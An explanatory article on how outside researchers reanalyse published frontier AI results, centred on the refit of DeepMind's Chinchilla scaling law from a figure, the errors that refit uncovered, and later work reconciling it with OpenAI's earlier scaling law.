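# Reanalysis of published frontier AI results by outside researchers

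## What outsiders can check without frontier compute

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and large companies train nearly all of them. When a company announces one, it usually publishes test scores or charts, and sometimes the model's answers or the code that graded them. Researchers outside the company can reanalyse this material at almost no cost compared with training a model.

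Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than a typical academic researcher has. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million to train Grok 4, using 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), an April 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, the typical respondent could use four GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic of training) for days at a time. Four H100s running without a break would need about 7,000 years to train Grok 4. Epoch AI's estimate relies on public statements from xAI that are often vague, but even if it is off by a factor of two or three, the training would still take those four chips thousands of years.

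The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments and other research. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produced 87 notable models in 2025 and academia produced one.

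A laptop is enough to fit a scaling law to published results. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) point out in *Ambiguous Fits* that the datasets behind such formulas often contain only a few dozen points.

### Reanalysis, replication and new experiments

Reanalysis is a new analysis of data, outputs or figures that someone else has produced and released. Replication means running the original experiment again to see whether the result recurs. Suppose a laboratory publishes its model's 500 answers to a mathematics test. Grading those answers again is reanalysis, even with a stricter marking scheme, because the model produces nothing new. Asking the same model the same questions and collecting new answers is replication. Downloading and testing a different, freely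 available model is a new experiment, which may bear on the same scientific question but cannot show whether the laboratory added up its marks correctly.

Other fields divide the subject differently. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) separates reproduction (the same data and the same analysis) from robustness checks (the same data, with other defensible analyses). Reanalysis covers both. In older papers, "reproducibility" and "replicability" may be reversed, because in 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, adopted definitions that swapped the two terms relative to most other sciences. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) recounts this history. Titles can also mislead, as when Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024),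 in *Chinchilla Scaling*, called their refit of a well-known scaling law "a replication attempt", though they trained no models and took their data from a published chart.

Reanalysis and replication catch different faults. If a bug corrupted the original training runs, the released numbers reflect it, and a reanalysis may never reveal it. A replication could reveal the bug, but it would not necessarily locate an arithmetic error in the original paper.

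### What a laboratory may release

What an outsider can recompute depends on what the laboratory has put out.

| Material | What an outsider can recompute | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Plotted figure | The approximate value of each point, then new fits and error estimates | Runs missing from the plot |
| Table | Averages, differences, ratios, rankings | The spread of results inside each cell |
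| Model outputs | Scores under another metric or marking scheme | Behaviour on other questions |
| Evaluation logs (records of what a model did and how it scored on each task) | Success rates by type of task, and whether the model passed by legitimate means | Runs without logs |
| Code | The original analysis step by step, and variants of it | Anything that needs unreleased data or models |
| Proofs | Each logical step, by hand or with proof-checking software | Failed attempts at the same problem |
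| A bare headline number | Its consistency with other published facts | Nearly everything else |

Outsiders can sometimes detect an error from only a reported score and a basic description of the test. For example, if a laboratory reports a score of 71% on a test of 40 tasks, with one attempt at each and no partial credit, something in the report is wrong, because 28 successes make 70% and 29 make 72.5%.

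Outside researchers can recover the data plotted in many papers' charts, because the charts are stored as vector graphics, which record the coordinates of every marker. They read those coordinates from the file and use the labelled ticks on each axis to convert them to data values. Sun and Xiao (2026) automated these steps in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* and recovered values to three or four significant figures. They estimate that tracing by hand with a mouse gives perhaps two or three. The ticks are the main limit on precision, since the stored coordinates are usually far more precise than any reading of the axis. A chart saved as an ordinary image has no such coordinates, so it has to be traced by hand.

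Developers released 80 of the 95 notable 2025 models in the AI Index without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing dataset sizes and parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model) for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

Evidence from social science suggests that sharing data and code makes published results easier to reproduce. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes attempts to reproduce results from 143 papers. Analysts got at least approximately the original result for 91% of the papers that shared both data and code, but for only 38% of those whose dataset they had to rebuild from public sources. Sharing may not explain the whole gap, since careful researchers may also be more willing to share. And when a rebuilt dataset gives a different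 result, the error may be in the rebuilding.

### Five kinds of error

A reanalysis can look for at least five kinds of error. The examples are invented.

- A computing mistake: a model solves 60 of the 80 tasks it attempts, and an analyst divides by 100 and reports 60% instead of 75%.
- A poor choice of fitted curve: four successive models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and a straight line through them predicts 120% for the sixth.
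- A misleading metric: a translation test counts the words shared with one reference translation, so a correct paraphrase scores close to zero.
- A wrong comparison group: a company announces that its chess program beats 95% of players, and the players are pupils at a primary school.
- Selective reporting: a laboratory runs the same noisy test on five days and publishes the best day.

Computing mistakes are the easiest to settle, because they have a right answer and both sides can usually agree on it once they see the code. Arguments about curves and metrics take longer. The dispute over emergent abilities, which researchers had reported as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, was largely about the choice of metric. Selective reporting is the hardest to catch from released material alone, because the laboratory left out the evidence.

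A reanalyst also makes choices, and a different answer does not by itself prove an error. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports on 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies, with at least five analysts working independently on each study. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion. Only 34% of the reanalyses with a comparable effect size came within a narrow margin of the original number. Self-rated statistical expertise made no visible difference. These were social science studies, many of them with more room for judgement than a test score has, but a critic who refits a published curve also has to show why the new analysis is better.

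### Power laws and logarithmic axes

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Suppose some quantity halves with every tenfold increase in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training. It might go 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1. On ordinary axes these points make a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, they lie on a straight line, because y = A / x^α becomes

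log y = log A − α log x.

The steepness of the line gives the exponent α, which is about 0.30 in this example.

Scaling laws usually add a floor:

L = E + A / x^α.

L is the loss, a model's average prediction error on text, and x is either compute, model size or amount of data. E is the part of the loss that no increase in x removes. With E = 1.7, the four values above become 2.5, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.8, and the line on logarithmic axes bends. An analyst who overlooks E and extends a straight line through the first two points will predict 1.76 and 1.48 for the next two. The second prediction is below E, so the model can never reach it.

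On a logarithmic axis, a marker halfway between the ticks for 10^18 and 10^20 stands for 10^19, a tenth of the upper value. Small errors in reading a marker's position also become larger errors in the value. Sun and Xiao put their calibration error at between 0.01% and 0.1% of the axis range. On an axis that spans six powers of ten, a 0.1% position error changes the value by about 1.4%.

### Fitting a curve

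A residual is the distance between a data point and the fitted curve. Least-squares fitting picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Squaring gives stray points a large influence on the fit, since a residual ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. Researchers fitting scaling laws therefore often use the Huber loss, which squares small residuals but grows only in proportion to large ones.

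Likelihood fitting picks the curve that, if true, would make the observed results most probable. When the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with constant spread, this gives the same answer as least squares. It also works for pass-or-fail results. Say a model passes two tasks and fails a third. A curve that assigned them success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43, so it fits better than a curve that assigned 0.5 to each, which has a likelihood of 0.125.

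Different curves can fit the same data almost equally well, though. On an invented set of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose fitting losses were both within 1% of the best possible value. When extended to 300 times the range of the data, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. On four real datasets, they considered every curve that fitted at least as well as the one from a standard procedure, and the compute estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that disagreement arises because the procedure stopped short of the best fit, with a fitting loss 2% to 180% above the minimum. Two teams can therefore publish quite different parameters for the same data without either making an arithmetic mistake, and the difference may matter little within the range of the data but a great deal beyond it.

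### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

A 95% confidence interval is a range of values for an estimate, calculated by a method that should capture the true value in about 95 out of 100 repeated samples. The interval's width usually shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval ten times narrower needs about a hundred times as much data. If a laboratory reports a very narrow interval from a few hundred runs, outsiders can work out, with little compute, roughly how many runs it would have needed.

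The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating a calculation on many random resamples of the same data. If a model solves tasks 1 to 7 of a ten-task test and fails 8, 9 and 10, it scores 70%. To make one resample, the analyst draws ten task numbers at random, putting each back before the next draw, so some tasks can appear more than once and others not at all. One resample might be 2, 2, 9, 5, 10, 1, 8, 9, 6, 4, which contains six successes and scores 60%. Another might be 7, 3, 3, 1, 8, 5, 6, 2, 7, 4, which scores 90%. After making several thousand resamples, the analyst sorts their scores and removes the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The remaining scores run from 50% to 90%, which is the 90% interval. With 70 successes on 100 tasks, the same procedure gives an interval of roughly 62% to 77%.

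To bootstrap a fitted curve, the analyst refits it to each resample and records how much the parameters vary. The method assumes that the items drawn are independent. If the ten tasks were three puzzles in slightly different wordings, they would contain much less information than ten independent tasks, and the analyst should instead draw whole puzzles, each with all its wordings. The bootstrap also doesn't test whether the curve has the right shape, so a straight line fitted to curved data can have a narrow interval and still predict badly.

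### The logistic curve

Success rates cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line is a poor description of how they change with difficulty. The logistic curve is S-shaped and stays within those limits:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(m − x))).

Here p is the probability of success, x is the difficulty of the task, m is the difficulty at which p is 50%, and b sets how steeply p falls as difficulty rises. Difficulty might be measured by the time a skilled person needs, with each doubling of that time adding 1 to x. If a model succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks and b is 1, the curve gives 73% for half-hour tasks and 27% for two-hour tasks, and it reaches 80% at about 23 minutes. If b is 0.5 instead, the 50% point is still one hour, but the 80% point drops to about 9 minutes. Two models with the same 50% point can therefore differ a good deal in the length of the tasks they complete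 reliably.

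## The Chinchilla scaling law refitted from a figure

A laboratory with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Training takes roughly C = 6ND FLOP (single arithmetic operations), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments processed in training. Each parameter is used in about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. The compute-optimal split between N and D gives the lowest loss for a given C.

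In early 2022 most of the largest models had been trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size, partly because an earlier scaling law from OpenAI had favoured growing the model over growing the data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, concluded that these models were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on. They recommended increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the field's rule of thumb.

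### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate how best to split a fixed amount of compute between model size and training tokens.

For the training-curve method, they trained each model size four times, for different lengths, and tracked the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had been trained on.

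For the fixed-budget method, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Plotted against model size, the final losses at each budget form a U-shaped curve. Loss is higher for small models because they lack capacity, and for large ones because the budget runs out before they have trained on enough text. A parabola fitted to the points estimates the model size with the lowest loss.

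The formula method fits one equation to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of text. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training. The team chose the five coefficients by minimizing the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses.

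Each method estimates the exponent a in N_opt ∝ C^a, where N_opt is the best model size for compute budget C. The training-curve method gave 0.50, the fixed-budget method 0.49 and the formula method 0.46. With an exponent of 0.50, the model and the amount of training text should each grow tenfold when the compute budget grows 100-fold. With 0.46, the model grows 8.3-fold and the text 12-fold.

This difference matters more the further the law is extrapolated. Gopher, DeepMind's existing model with 280 billion parameters, had used nearly 200 times the largest of the nine compute budgets. For a budget of that size, the formula method put the best model at 40 billion parameters, while the other two methods gave about 70 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed the disagreement and attributed it to a slight bend in the relation between compute and best model size on logarithmic axes. They argued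 that the Huber loss gave more weight to the larger runs, where the bend favours smaller models. This explanation was reasonable, but most of the gap had a different cause.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter version. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gave an Outstanding Paper award to the conference version of their paper, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*.

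### From coloured dots to a dataset

DeepMind never released the losses of the individual runs as a table. The preprint does contain a scatter plot with one dot per run, in which the horizontal position gives training compute, the height gives model size and the colour gives loss. Besiroglu and colleagues, at Epoch AI, turned that plot back into numbers in 2024:

1. They downloaded the PDF and converted it to SVG, a vector format written as text, and a script collected the position and fill colour of every dot.
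2. They used the axis labels to convert coordinates into FLOP and parameters. The model-size axis has labels but no tick marks, so they assumed that the middle of each label sits level with its value.
3. Compute and model size together give the number of training tokens, since D = C/(6N).
4. To turn colours into losses, they went down the figure's colour bar pixel by pixel and matched each colour to its height on the bar. The bar covers losses from 2.00 to 5.00 on a logarithmic scale and has only 256 colours. Neighbouring colours therefore differ by about 0.36%, and the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01.

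This gave them 245 of DeepMind's "over 400" runs. Five of these, all with budgets of around 10^19 FLOP, were large models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't explain these losses and dropped the five runs from the main fit.

They fitted the formula to the remaining 240 using the original method, which minimises a Huber loss, with the same threshold and grid of starting values. The grid has 4,500 combinations, which guards against settling on a local minimum. The standard errors come from 4,000 bootstrap resamples.

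### Two sets of coefficients

The published paper gives rounded exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values in comments that the original authors had left in the preprint's source files.

| Coefficient | Printed by DeepMind | Unrounded, from the source files | Epoch AI refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
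| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The fivefold change in B is the least informative line in the table. A larger B with a larger β gives nearly the same curve over the range of the data, so the standard error of B is very large. The important changes are in E and β, which each moved by about four standard errors. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, B rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, while the exponent a stayed at 0.51 and the best ratio was 25.6 tokens per parameter.

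Part of the mismatch comes from rounding. The third term of the formula is B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. At 10^11 tokens, rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes this term too large by a factor of (10^11)^0.0049, or about 1.13. The term is about 0.30 at that point, so the printed formula predicts losses roughly 0.04 too high. This error is four times the error in reading a loss from a colour in the figure, and it shifts nearly all the predictions in the same direction. Restoring the missing digits closes about 87% of the gap in log-likelihood between the printed formula and the refit.

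The rest comes from the optimizer, the software that searched for the best coefficients. It improves its answer step by step and stops when the improvement falls below a preset minimum. With DeepMind's Huber threshold of 0.001, a run whose log loss is 0.01 away from the curve adds only about 0.00001 to the total. DeepMind's code averaged these numbers over the runs when it should have summed them. Averaging over 400 runs doesn't change which coefficients are best, but it makes every improvement 400 times smaller, so the optimizer stopped before it reached them.

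When Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their reanalysis in April 2024, they did not know either cause. They reported only that the formula fitted the recovered data badly and that its stated uncertainty was implausible. They could show from the figure that something had gone wrong with the fit, but identifying the cause required access to the original code. The original authors then confirmed the early stop, and Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, explained it publicly on Twitter.

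Besiroglu and colleagues also tested whether the unrounded coefficients could have been the true optimum, with the refit differing only because it used a subset of the runs. They put the probability of so large a difference, if that were the explanation, below 10^-48. The DeepMind confirmation is better evidence than this probability, which depends on the extreme tail of a normal approximation and shouldn't be taken literally.

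### What the coefficients recommend

The best model size follows from the formula by calculus. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves the loss as a function of N alone, and setting its slope to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At the best split, in other words, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N gives

N_opt = G(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α + β)).

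Chinchilla's own budget was 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, so C/6 is 9.8 × 10^22. The three sets of coefficients then give:

| Coefficients | a | G | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 0.4516 | 1.345 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Unrounded | 0.4565 | 1.300 | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 0.5126 | 0.1196 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

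Besiroglu and colleagues give about 70 tokens per parameter for the original fit. The unrounded coefficients reach 70 only at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times Chinchilla's budget, but at either budget the original formula gives roughly three times as many tokens per parameter as DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The refitted formula is consistent with the ratio DeepMind used.

The first row also shows that a reader with a calculator could have found a problem in 2022. The original figure marks 40 billion parameters as the best size for Gopher's budget, which was 2% smaller than Chinchilla's, but the printed coefficients give 32 billion.

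Following the faulty fit would have done DeepMind little harm. It would have led to a model with 41 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. According to the refitted formula, that model's loss would have been only about 0.003 above the best possible for the same compute, and the best split between parameters and tokens could have matched it with about 11% less compute. Loss changes so little near the optimum that even a threefold error in the ratio of tokens to parameters matters little at this scale. For the same reason, Chinchilla's better results than Gopher, which had about one token per parameter, are good evidence for training smaller models on more text but little evidence about whether the right ratio is 20 or 60.

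If the refit is right, the share of compute wasted by following the original coefficients grows with the compute budget. At 10^26 FLOP, 170 times Chinchilla's budget, the optimal model under the unrounded original coefficients has 424 billion parameters and is trained on about 93 tokens per parameter. Under the refit, it has about a trillion parameters and is trained on 16 tokens per parameter, and following the original would waste about 23% of the compute. But even with the refit, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the data were consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at that budget and above.

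### An interval that needed 600,000 runs

The claim about the stated uncertainty needed almost no data. For the formula method, DeepMind had reported an 80% confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, a width of 0.001. Besiroglu and colleagues got a standard error of 0.018 from their 240 runs. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors either side of the estimate, so theirs is about 0.046 wide, which they round to 0.05, or 50 times the reported width.

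An interval 50 times narrower needs 50² = 2,500 times as much data, and 240 × 2,500 is 600,000 runs. DeepMind had reported "over 400" runs, which Besiroglu and colleagues took to mean between 400 and 500. Their paper mistakenly gives the multiplication as 240 × 2116 = 600,000. The 2,116 is 46², the factor they would have got without rounding 0.046 up to 0.05, and it gives about 508,000 runs. Another sentence in the paper swaps the axes of DeepMind's figure. Neither error affects the argument, since DeepMind would still have needed about a thousand times as many runs as it had.

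DeepMind's reported intervals were also inconsistent with each other. The exponent for training tokens, b, is α/(α + β), so a and b must add up to exactly 1. But the interval for b was 0.542 to 0.543, and no value in it adds up to 1 with any value in the interval for a.

The early stop also explains the narrow interval. DeepMind had estimated its uncertainty by refitting the formula to 100 random samples of the runs. According to Borgeaud, the optimizer stopped early on these as well, and the coefficients barely moved from their starting values. This left the 100 estimates nearly identical.

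### A dispute over one line

Epoch AI's weakest step was reading the model-size axis, where it had to guess how the labels lined up with their values. Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, extracted the points again from the original PDF without converting the file. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (Jones, 2024), he reported that his compute values matched Epoch's to five decimal places but the model sizes differed by about 10%. He attributed the difference to an error in Epoch's estimate of the label positions.

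Jones had calibrated the axis from two reference points, the top edge of the plot at 100 billion parameters and a dashed line labelled 40 billion. When he wrote to the Epoch authors, Besiroglu replied that the line marked a calculated optimum of 39.5 or 39.6 billion, which the label had rounded. Jones checked this against a neighbouring panel of the figure and got 39.554 billion. He said the difference was enough to explain the 10%.

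An error of 1% in a reference point can produce an error of nearly 10% in the data because the two reference points are close together. They are 0.4 orders of magnitude apart on the logarithmic axis, while the smallest models are three orders of magnitude below the top edge. Extending the scale that far multiplies the error by about 7.5.

The post still shows "corrected" label positions and a new fit, but both assume the line is at exactly 40 billion. With 39.554 billion, the spacing is 97.418 units per factor of ten, as in Epoch's code, so Epoch's calibration seems to have been right. Even the fit based on 40 billion hardly differs from Epoch's, with α falling from 0.35 to 0.33 and β staying at 0.37.

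### Decoding the figure automatically

Sun and Xiao avoided both the unmarked axis and the colour bar by using a different figure from the same paper. It plots loss against model size for the fixed-budget runs, so they could read the loss from a marker's position. The colours stand for compute budgets. The software recovered 115 runs.

They also derived a bound on the error of such a reading. Suppose the plotting software places a value v at position u = sv + t on the page, where s is the scale of the axis and t its offset. The error in the recovered value is then at most about

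Δ/(2|s|) + ε(|v| + |t/s|).

Δ is the smallest step between positions that the file format can record, and ε is the relative error in the reader's estimate of s and t. The part from Δ depends on the file. The part from ε is usually much larger and depends on how the reader calibrates the axes. Jones's 40-billion line is an example of faulty calibration with accurate stored coordinates.

The file format still greatly affects the first part. Matplotlib, the standard Python plotting library, writes marker positions to ten decimal places in PDF, six in SVG and three in PostScript, which preserved about 42, 32 and 19 binary digits in Sun and Xiao's tests. Plots from the statistics language R kept about 18 or 14.5, depending on which PDF exporter produced them. Converting a matplotlib PDF to SVG, as Epoch AI did, cuts the 42 digits to about 28.

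None of this could have made Epoch's reanalysis less accurate, because Epoch had to read the losses from a colour bar that distinguishes only 256 levels, far fewer than the roughly 270 million positions that 28 binary digits can distinguish along an axis.

Sun and Xiao used the 115 runs to estimate *a* at about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. That is more than 40 times the width DeepMind had reported and almost the same as Epoch's. Because they read the losses from positions rather than colours, their result makes it very unlikely that errors in reading the figure caused the wide interval.

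They suggest a different cause for the narrow interval. They could reproduce it by starting the fit to each resample from the coefficients already fitted to the full data, a common shortcut. This is compatible with Borgeaud's account, because the shortcut should produce a false interval only if the optimizer also stops before finding the best coefficients for that resample. Borgeaud's explanation deserves more weight in any case, because he had access to the original code.

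### How many parameters did each model have?

All these analyses rely on DeepMind's own parameter counts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the counts for 50 models from the number of layers and the dimensions listed in the Chinchilla paper. They used the standard formula for this type of network, which includes four matrices of parameters in each attention layer, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. Their results differed from the reported size for every model, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%.

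Counting five matrices instead of four reproduced 44 of the 50 reported sizes. For example, the standard formula gives the smallest model 42 million parameters, while the modified one gives 44 million, the size DeepMind reported. The remaining six sizes still differed from the reported ones by up to 8.7%.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran Epoch AI's fitting code on all three versions of the model sizes. None of the five coefficients changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio fell slightly as compute budgets grew, by 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase with the reported sizes and by 0.6 with the standard formula. The uncertainty is too large to tell whether the standard formula really gives a flatter trend.

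They then distorted the sizes on purpose, in four ways, to see how bad the counts would have to be before the advice changed:

- Multiplying every size by the same number leaves the exponents alone, and the fit absorbs the change by adjusting A. The recommended ratio stays flat across budgets but moves to a different level. By the formula for G, overstating every size by 15% would lower a ratio of 20 to between 17 and 18.
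- Adding the same number to every size affects small models far more than large ones, and this changes α. With additions and subtractions of up to 40 million parameters, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.
- Stretching or compressing the whole range of sizes, so that large models look even larger or less large than they are, also changes α and tilts the ratio.
- Random errors mostly widen the uncertainty, though they also raise the recommended ratio.

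Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that Chinchilla's main results withstand sizable errors. That is fair for the discrepancy they found in the table, which made little difference, but less clear for additive errors. If β stays near 0.37, raising α from 0.20 to 0.48 lowers the exponent a from 0.65 to 0.43. The recommendation then shifts from growing the model much faster than the data to growing the data faster than the model. The extreme cases are unrealistic, since subtracting 40 million parameters would remove nearly all of the smallest model. But leaving out the parameters that store the vocabulary, as some scaling studies do, introduces an error of the same general kind.

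### Is the formula itself right?

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested how well A/N^α + B/D^β describes Epoch's 240 recovered runs, which Epoch's bootstrapped standard errors don't measure. They fitted the formula to a random 80% of the runs, predicted the losses of the other 20%, and repeated this for 20 random splits. They did the same with a small neural network and with kernel regression, which predicts each value from nearby data points. Neither method assumes a particular formula.

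Both flexible methods cut the average squared error on the unseen runs almost in half. Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted a separate curve of loss against training tokens for each model size. The exponent on D, which is a single number in the Chinchilla formula, ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 across sizes. Separate curves have many more adjustable coefficients and were bound to fit more closely, but a spread that wide suggests that the effect of extra data depends on the size of the model, contrary to the formula's assumption.

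They recommend replacing the formula with neural-network regression. The evidence supports this for finding the best split within the range of the data. It is weaker for extrapolation, the main use of a scaling law, because the held-out runs came from the same range as the fitted ones. A neural network's design also doesn't ensure sensible predictions at budgets far beyond those in its training data. They warn that their fitted exponents changed with the range of data they included, an uncertainty that the usual bootstrap intervals leave out.

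The choice hardly affects the compute-optimal split. The neural network gave a = 0.482 and b = 0.504, so model size and data should still grow at nearly the same rate.

### What survived

Equal scaling has held up well. The training-curve method, the fixed-budget method, Epoch's refit, the automatically decoded figure and the neural network all give a value of a between 0.48 and 0.51. Of the estimates discussed here, only the 0.46 from the optimizer that stopped early falls outside that range. The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has also held up at Chinchilla's budget, where the refit gives 18, but it is much less certain for larger models.

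The refit did not support the formula's printed coefficients, the interval of 0.001, or the advice to use 60 or 70 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that other researchers had used the coefficients in theories of why scaling laws exist, and to work out how to divide compute between training a model and running it. The errors did not undermine DeepMind's choice of model size for Chinchilla, because the team had two other methods to rely on, but they did affect anyone who took only the formula from the paper.

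All of these checks use the same DeepMind training runs, so none of them could rule out a fault in the training itself. Laboratories that trained their own models provide stronger support on that point. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Google's 2023 technical report on its PaLM 2 models, which also found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

The 20-to-1 rule is still a reference point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches it but notes that it only gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a smaller one on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run.

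## Conflicts between published scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the compute budget. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.50. For a hundredfold increase in compute, OpenAI's exponent implies a model 29 times as large trained on 3.5 times as many tokens, while DeepMind's implies a tenfold increase in both.

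OpenAI's fitted law for the best model size was 1.3 billion × (C/(8.64 × 10^19))^0.73 parameters, where C is training compute in FLOP. At Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, this gives about 820 billion parameters and 120 billion training tokens. DeepMind used 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla.

Later work supported DeepMind's answer on which split gives the better model, but didn't explain why OpenAI's answer was different. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each training step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, and OpenAI had not matched this decay to the length of each run. In 2024, two groups proposed other explanations, one working mostly from the published papers and the other training new models.

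### Simulating OpenAI's experiment

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started from a difference in how OpenAI and DeepMind counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each entry in its vocabulary. DeepMind counted these numbers as parameters and OpenAI did not. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but most of a very small one, and OpenAI's models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings.

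To convert one count into the other, let N be the parameters outside the embeddings and N_T the total. If models keep the same proportions as they grow, N rises with the cube of the network's width, while the embeddings rise only in proportion to the width. The embeddings therefore grow as the cube root of N:

N_T = N + ωN^(1/3).

Pearce and Song fitted ω = 47,491 to the model sizes in the Chinchilla paper. They then put N_T into the Chinchilla formula but measured compute as OpenAI had, without embeddings, so that D = C/(6N):

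L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B/(C/(6N))^β.

Setting the slope with respect to N to zero gives nearly the same condition for the best split as before:

αAs/N_T^α = βB/D^β, with s = (N^(2/3) + ω/3)/(N^(2/3) + ω).

The new factor s is the percentage by which the total grows when N grows by 1%. It rises from 1/3 in the smallest models to 1 in the largest. Because s changes with N, the best model size no longer follows a power law in C. It has only a local exponent g, the slope at one point on logarithmic axes. Taking logarithms of the condition and differentiating gives a result that simplifies to

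g = β/(β + αs − r),

where r is the percentage by which s rises when N grows by 1%. In very large models s is 1 and r is 0, which leaves the usual Chinchilla exponent, β/(α + β). In very small ones s is 1/3 and r is again close to 0, so α counts for only a third as much and g rises to 0.76. Between these extremes r is positive. Each 1% added to N then adds a larger percentage to the total than the 1% before it, so enlarging the model stays worthwhile for longer and g climbs almost to 1.

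With Epoch AI's corrected Chinchilla coefficients, the formula gives these values:

| Parameters without embeddings | Embeddings as share of total | s | Local exponent g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 4.5% | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 100 billion | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.51 |

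A single power law fitted across OpenAI's range of model sizes will have an exponent among the higher values. Pearce and Song generated loss curves for 20 imaginary models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a power law to the best model size at each compute budget. The exponent was 0.78 with the corrected coefficients and 0.74 with DeepMind's original ones.

The same simulation nearly removes a second disagreement, over how fast loss falls with compute. OpenAI reported that the loss falls as C^−0.057, while in the corrected Chinchilla formula the loss above its floor E falls as C^−0.178. When Pearce and Song fitted a formula with no floor, like OpenAI's, to their simulated losses, they got an exponent of −0.069.

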